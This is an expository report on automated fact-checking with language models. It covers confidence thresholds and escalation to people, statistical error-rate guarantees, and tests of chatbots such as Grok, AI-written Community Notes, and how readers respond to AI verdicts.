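Parts of this work don't require a model's judgement. If a database lookup returns an opinion with the right name, the case exists. A failed lookup is much weaker evidence that a case doesn't exist, because CourtListener lacked about 10% of the nearly 28,000 citations that Liu and colleagues collected from real briefs. The planted citations to non-existent cases were unusually easy to expose because they referred to series of law reports that don't exist. A program with a list of the real series could have rejected them without searching for the cases.

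A program can also search an opinion for the exact words of a quotation. Where the full text is available, this would catch every altered quotation, including those the agents missed. It would also flag harmless differences, such as "fact checking" for "factchecking" or brackets around a changed letter. Someone has to decide which differences matter. Liu and colleagues did so by making flags on doubtful cases optional, so a system gained credit for flagging one but lost nothing for leaving it unflagged.

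Arithmetic is similar. A program can use the cruise operator's accounts to confirm the 1.0% rise in net interest expense claimed in the CAAFC study. But it can't show by calculation that these are the right accounts, because the claim doesn't include the company's name.

Even without a source, a program can find some errors by looking for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. Exactly one statement in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Suppose two models both accept the false statement in 10 pairs, and in six of those pairs both also accept the true one. A program can report the six shared errors without human labels, but it would miss the other four, because a model that accepts only the false statement doesn't contradict itself. The test therefore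 finds fewer errors in models that contradict themselves less often.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

A panel can send a case to a person whenever its members disagree. If Kohli's panel had done this on the MNLI pairs, a person would have had to read 681 of the 1,000 pairs, and about 29 of the other 319 verdicts would still have been wrong because all the judges had made the same mistake.

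Another option is to accept a judge's verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold, using labelled cases to measure how reliable the judge is above it. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies this to judging which of two texts people would prefer. A cheaper model decides the cases where its confidence is high enough and passes the rest to a stronger one. If even the strongest model's confidence is too low, the system gives no verdict. On pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people, the system decided 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its stated or computed confidence was at least 90% met the target in only 42% of trials. The method's guarantee covers only agreement with people's preferences, so it doesn't establish whether a claim is true.

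*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds a web search to the checking of factual answers. The judge receives a question and a proposed answer, and first decides from memory whether the answer is right. If it is not confident enough, it searches the web and decides again, using a separate confidence threshold. If it is still unsure, it abstains and marks the case for a person. The user sets the maximum acceptable error rate among the verdicts it gives.

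The table applies their results to 1,000 answers, with Qwen3-14B as the judge. The first pair of columns is for trivia questions and the second is for harder questions from the HotpotQA dataset. The wrong verdicts are those that would remain if the judge's error rate exactly matched the target.

| Target error rate | Trivia: cases for a person | Trivia: wrong verdicts | Harder: cases for a person | Harder: wrong verdicts |
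| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 790 | 11 | 980 | 1 |
| 10% | 220 | 78 | 740 | 26 |
| 15% | 20 | 147 | 360 | 96 |
| 20% | 0 | 200 | 140 | 172 |

Lowering the target from 10% to 5% raises the number of trivia cases a person must read from 220 to 790. On the harder questions, a 5% target means a person must read almost all the cases.

The amount a person must read also depends on whether the newsroom wants to limit errors across all verdicts or only the judge's, which are the only ones the target covers. Suppose it wants at most 10% of all 1,000 verdicts to be wrong, and the person makes no mistakes. On the harder questions, a 15% target for the judge is enough, because its 96 wrong verdicts are 9.6% of the total. The person then reads 360 cases instead of 740.

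Searching the web saved much of this work. With a target of 20%, the judge gave a verdict on 86% of the harder questions with search and 35% without it. But no person took part in the experiment. Another language model marked the answers right or wrong by comparing them with reference answers, so the error rates measure disagreement with that model.

### When the error rate is guaranteed

Badshah and colleagues set their thresholds with a statistical bound. They count the judge's errors on labelled cases and calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given the sample size. They accept a threshold if this upper bound is below the target.

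If a judge makes no errors on n labelled cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). It therefore takes at least 59 cases to support a target error rate of 5%, and 299 for 1%. A judge that makes some errors needs a larger sample. Only cases that the judge was confident enough to decide count towards these totals, so people have to label more.

The guarantee holds if the labelled cases are a random sample of the kind of case the judge will meet later, the labels are right, and the thresholds were fixed before anyone looked at the labelled cases. Badshah and colleagues instead searched those same cases for the pair of thresholds that let the judge decide the most cases, which can make the error rate look lower than it is. They also report a stricter version that corrects for this search. In their main tests, the average error rate stayed at or below the target for every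 combination of judge and dataset.

Conformal methods give a similar guarantee for whole answers. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split an answer into claims, score how certain each one is, and remove those below a threshold. To set the threshold, they take answers with labelled claims and find, for each answer, the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. With 99 labelled answers and a target of 90%, they would sort these thresholds from lowest to highest and use the 90th.

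The argument requires the new answer to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that any order of the 100 answers is equally likely. The new answer's threshold is then equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions, so there is a 90% chance that the 90th threshold is strict enough to leave only correct claims. On biographies by GPT-4, this method raised the share of answers without a false claim from 30% to 80% and kept most of the claims.

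The guarantee holds only on average across questions. A checker that handles questions about both celebrities and obscure scientists could meet a 90% target overall while doing much worse on the scientists. An answer also counts as correct if the method has removed everything in it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that strict targets left many answers empty or uninformative.

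They also tested new answers that differed from the labelled ones. When the labelled claims came from GPT-4 but the new answers came from a small Qwen model, accuracy could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. It also fell sharply when the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims of the same kind to the labelled data brought accuracy back to the target, but left far more answers empty. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models and found that even changing the randomness of their output, or storing their weights less precisely, could make earlier reliability figures too optimistic. A newsroom that switches to a new model may therefore need people to label new cases before it can rely on the guarantee again.

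## Automated fact-checking in public use and the people who rely on it

Members of the public check claims by asking a chatbot, reading the AI summary above their search results, or tagging a bot on social media. They rarely use a checker with a tuned threshold and a guaranteed error rate, and usually only the reader reviews the answer. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* argues for independent tests, citing Google's figure of 2.5 billion monthly users for its AI Overviews search summaries.

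### The same questions every day

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff wrote model answers and scored the chatbots' answers by hand. The five criteria were factual accuracy, being up to date, consistency over time, openness about sources and uncertainty, and balance on civic questions.

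Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some presented old figures or policies as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. An answer that patients pay for prescriptions, for example, would be right for England but wrong for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer.

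Most tests include each question only once, so they can miss this inconsistency. A chatbot that answers a question correctly nine days out of ten will probably pass a single test. Over ten weeks, though, it will give a wrong answer on about seven days, and people who ask on those days will have no way of knowing that the answer is wrong.

### Fake images and propaganda

Full Fact (2026) had already tested chatbots on harder material, namely false claims and fake images circulating online, and reported 39 major errors over five months. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, accepted an AI-generated video of a small boat crossing the English Channel as real. ChatGPT, Grok and two versions of Google's Gemini did the same with an AI-generated picture of Earth, supposedly taken on the Artemis II moon mission. Some errors persisted after Full Fact had written about the material. Gemini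 3.1 Pro still called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated. Publishing a fact-check therefore doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will find or use it. The 39 errors can't be converted into an error rate without the total number of answers.

Chatbots did better in a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The researchers wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. After Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv, for example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it. They put the 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

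The chatbots debunked the propaganda stories about three quarters of the time. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted only the worst failures. A chatbot failed if its answer never challenged the story, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated it. By this measure, chatbots failed in 12 of 180 answers (7%) and search engines on 18 of 120 pages (15%), according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*.

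This measure is lenient to both. If chatbots debunked 75% of the stories and failed completely on 7%, about 18% of their answers were muddled. Meta AI, for example, attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. A search page passed if it had one sound link among several false ones, even though the reader still had to choose the right one. Russia's Yandex, one of the four search engines, may have accounted for more than its share of the failures. The chatbots' advantage is also less certain than 300 results might suggest, because the test used only 15 stories.

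The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and usually debunked the story. Microsoft Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half and usually did not debunk it. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and that people rarely ask such questions.

| | Full Fact's benchmark | Full Fact's August test | NPR and NewsGuard |
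| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Material | 22 factual and civic questions | False claims and fake or miscaptioned images | 15 propaganda stories, two questions each |
| Timing | Daily for ten weeks | Before and after Full Fact wrote about them | Mid-July 2026 |
| Scoring | Five criteria | Major errors | Whether the answer challenged the story |
| Compared with | Full Fact's own answers | Full Fact's own findings | NewsGuard's fact-checks, and search engines |

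These designs probably explain much of the difference between the results. NPR asked about stories in words, and some had circulated long enough for other people to write about them. Many of Full Fact's examples were pictures or videos, which a chatbot has to recognise before it can look for anything written about them. Abu-Fadel cites a study in which models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of the others. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to disprove, so their articles may not explain the whole gap.

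Chatbots have scored much lower in other tests. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by the company Forum AI in which 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so most of the failures must have been for bias or sourcing alone.

### "@grok is this true?"

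A user of X who doubts a post can tag Grok in a reply and get a public answer, typically within about a minute. Users sent Grok and its rival Perplexity more than 1.5 million English-language requests to check posts between February and September 2025, according to a study by Renault and colleagues that Wack and Warren (2026) cite in *Fact-check?*

An earlier version of that study, *@Grok Is This True?*, compared the bots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings matched those of the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's did so 57.7% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time. In the latest version, with 188 posts, Grok-3 matched a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time. The gap between Grok's rate and the fact-checkers' rate shrank from 9.5 points to 1.4, but more than half of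 that change came from lower agreement among the fact-checkers.

On these posts, Grok agreed with a professional about as often as a second professional did. That is a low standard, since two professionals disagreed on four posts in ten, and the agreement rate does not show who was right. On 13.6% of the posts that both bots rated, one called the claim true and the other called it false.

To study what people ask about, Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 and analysed those about original posts that were still online. Grok judged 51.4% of the posts true, counting only those on which it gave a firm verdict. This figure depends on Grok being right. Perplexity agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones in a sample that excluded posts Perplexity could not resolve. This agreement supports the estimate but does not prove it, because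 two models can make the same mistakes.

Professional fact-checkers publish far fewer "true" verdicts, which made up only 8% of the verdicts from 39 organisations in a dataset that Wack and Warren analysed. A checker that tends to answer "refuted" when unsure therefore gains marks on AVeriTeC, a benchmark built from fact-checkers' articles, but it would reject many true claims in the posts that people ask Grok about.

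Grok's weakness with images may affect fewer requests than Full Fact's examples suggest. About 90% of the requests that Grok answered were about whether a stated claim was true, and only 5% were about whether a picture or video was authentic. But those image and video requests can matter a great deal during a war. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of the June 2025 conflict and found inaccurate and contradictory answers, including about an AI-generated video. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes similar problems in the 2026 Middle East conflict, where Grok sometimes missed manipulated material, but also reports that it sometimes answered correctly and cited professionals such as the Iranian fact-checking site Factnameh.

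Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most?* accepts that Grok may be right more often than wrong over many posts, but strongly advises against trusting it on a single fast-moving story or war image. Grok also often gives readers little help in checking its answers themselves. In Wack and Warren's data, only 30% of its answers named a source or included a link.

### Notes that people rate before they appear

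Community Notes, X's other system for checking posts, gives people the final decision. Volunteers write short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Before AI took part, about 11% of notes reached this agreement, taking 15.5 hours on average, according to research cited in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025).

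In 2025 X began to let developers submit notes written by AI. Raters assess these notes the same way as human notes, and a label shows that AI wrote them. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study from an American free-market think tank, counted 31,464 AI notes between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4% of all notes. Raters approved 18.0% of them for display, more than double the rate for human notes. The AI share of visible notes then grew quickly, and in the first three weeks of May 2026 eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of them, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

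The doubled approval rate may be due more to the posts than to the writing. X gives AI writers only posts that enough users have flagged as possibly misleading, whereas people can write a note on any post. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI writer's notes and 18% of the human notes. The human rate matches the one R Street found for AI notes in general.

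However, their AI writer was at a disadvantage because X's formula marks down notes with few ratings. Where a post received both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first, and earlier notes collect more ratings. The median human note had 51 ratings and the median AI note had 22. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in how many would qualify for display could have been due to chance. Politically moderate raters rated AI notes about ten percentage points higher than human notes on average. The advantage was smaller among raters with stronger political leanings, especially on the right.

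People seem to like AI notes at least as much as human ones on the same posts. Raters' comments suggest they find the AI notes more neutral and better sourced. But a high rating means people found a note helpful, and a well-written note with good-looking sources can still be wrong. Fact-checkers would need to check displayed notes independently to find out how often that happens. The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which fits Full Fact's findings on fake images.

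### Whether readers correct a wrong verdict

A human rater or reader can only act as a safeguard by noticing when the AI is wrong. Experiments suggest that people often don't.

PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* describes an experiment, published by DeVerna and colleagues in 2024, in which participants judged 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw no fact-checks, some saw ChatGPT's, some could choose whether to see ChatGPT's, and some saw human ones. ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines but gave uncertain verdicts on most of the true ones. Overall, its fact-checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas the human fact-checks did. People believed a true headline less when ChatGPT wrongly called it false, and believed a false headline more when ChatGPT gave an uncertain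 verdict.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowd workers check claims using either ChatGPT's explanations or passages found by a search system. Those who read explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they tended to follow the explanation when it was wrong. Showing arguments for both sides reduced this problem, but people did no better with either these arguments or a combination of ChatGPT's explanation and search results than with search results alone.

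The models in these two experiments are now obsolete, but newer work also finds that people tend to follow AI verdicts. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, reported in *@Grok Is This True?*, AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks did in other studies. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew a verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, found in three experiments with 3,978 people that fact-checks still helped readers tell true from false when they knew AI had been involved.

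These results fit the earlier ones if readers mostly move towards whatever verdict they see. A better checker would then make them better informed, though its remaining errors would still mislead them. This could also explain why chatbots have not visibly left the public worse informed. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates that about one in eight voters used chatbots for information around the 2024 general election, and finds little evidence that using them makes people less informed.

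It is less clear why people follow wrong advice. Research by the Open Data Institute, described in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, suggests that they overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own.

A reviewer can also make things worse by overturning correct verdicts. Let e be the share of the checker's verdicts that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and o the share of right verdicts that the reviewer wrongly overturns. For true-or-false verdicts, reviewing reduces the number of errors only if

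ec > (1 − e)o

Suppose a checker makes 100 errors in 1,000 verdicts, and a reviewer corrects half of them but wrongly overturns 5% of the correct verdicts. The reviewer removes 50 errors and adds 45, leaving 95. If a better checker makes only 50 errors, the same reviewer removes 25 and adds about 48, raising the total from 50 to about 73. People who review every verdict therefore have to get better at it as the checker improves, to avoid adding more errors than they remove.

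The experiments tested members of the public. Professional fact-checkers who look up primary sources would probably do better. Reviewers could also reach their own verdict before seeing the AI's, so that it can't influence them. That would take longer, which is a problem if the AI was meant to save time.

### What fact-checkers and advocates of automation argue

Fact-checking organisations don't oppose automation in itself, and Full Fact uses AI. It mainly wants outside scrutiny of AI companies, which it argues should not be "marking their own homework". The Indian fact-checking site Alt News is more critical. In *You Know Nothing, Grok*, it warns that Grok draws on posts on X, which may be false. If enough people repeat a rumour there, their posts could look like evidence that it is true.

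The fact-checkers' strongest argument is that chatbots depend on their work. Grok cites them, and models reject false stories more often if a fact-checker has already covered them. In the PolitiFact evaluation, models did far better when given the site's own summaries. If readers switch to chatbots and fact-checkers lose their audience or funding, the chatbots could lose some of their best evidence. Nobody has shown this happening to professional organisations, but there are signs of a decline among volunteers. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou, who found that the numbers of Community Notes, contributors and ratings all fell below the previous trend in the three months after Grok's launch. Other changes at X in those months could have contributed.

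Advocates of automation can point to the claims that people never check. Wack and Warren found that 84% of the posts that users questioned had no Community Note, and only 3.3% had one on display. Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note. Its median response time was 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. A researcher quoted by Columbia Journalism Review said that a correction does most to limit a post's spread if it comes early. Automation can also tell people that a post is true. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes to confirm posts in Wack and Warren's data, but X's rules let it display only notes that call a post misleading.

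Without Grok, most of these posts would probably have received no answer. A better verdict the next day is of little use to someone deciding whether to share a post now. But reliable evidence is scarcest in the first minutes, when chatbots have made some of their worst mistakes. The case for fast answers is therefore strongest for doubtful posts about established facts, such as an old statistic or a misquoted law, and weakest for breaking news.

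*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes a compromise in which both AI and people write notes but only people decide which ones X displays. It argues that readers' trust should come from the raters, whoever wrote the note. R Street's *AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X's Community Notes Platform* argues that raters can already judge AI notes without outside oversight, and that separate rules in each American state would mainly hurt the small developers behind the most productive AI writers. R Street's argument applies only to notes, because Grok's replies appear without a vote.
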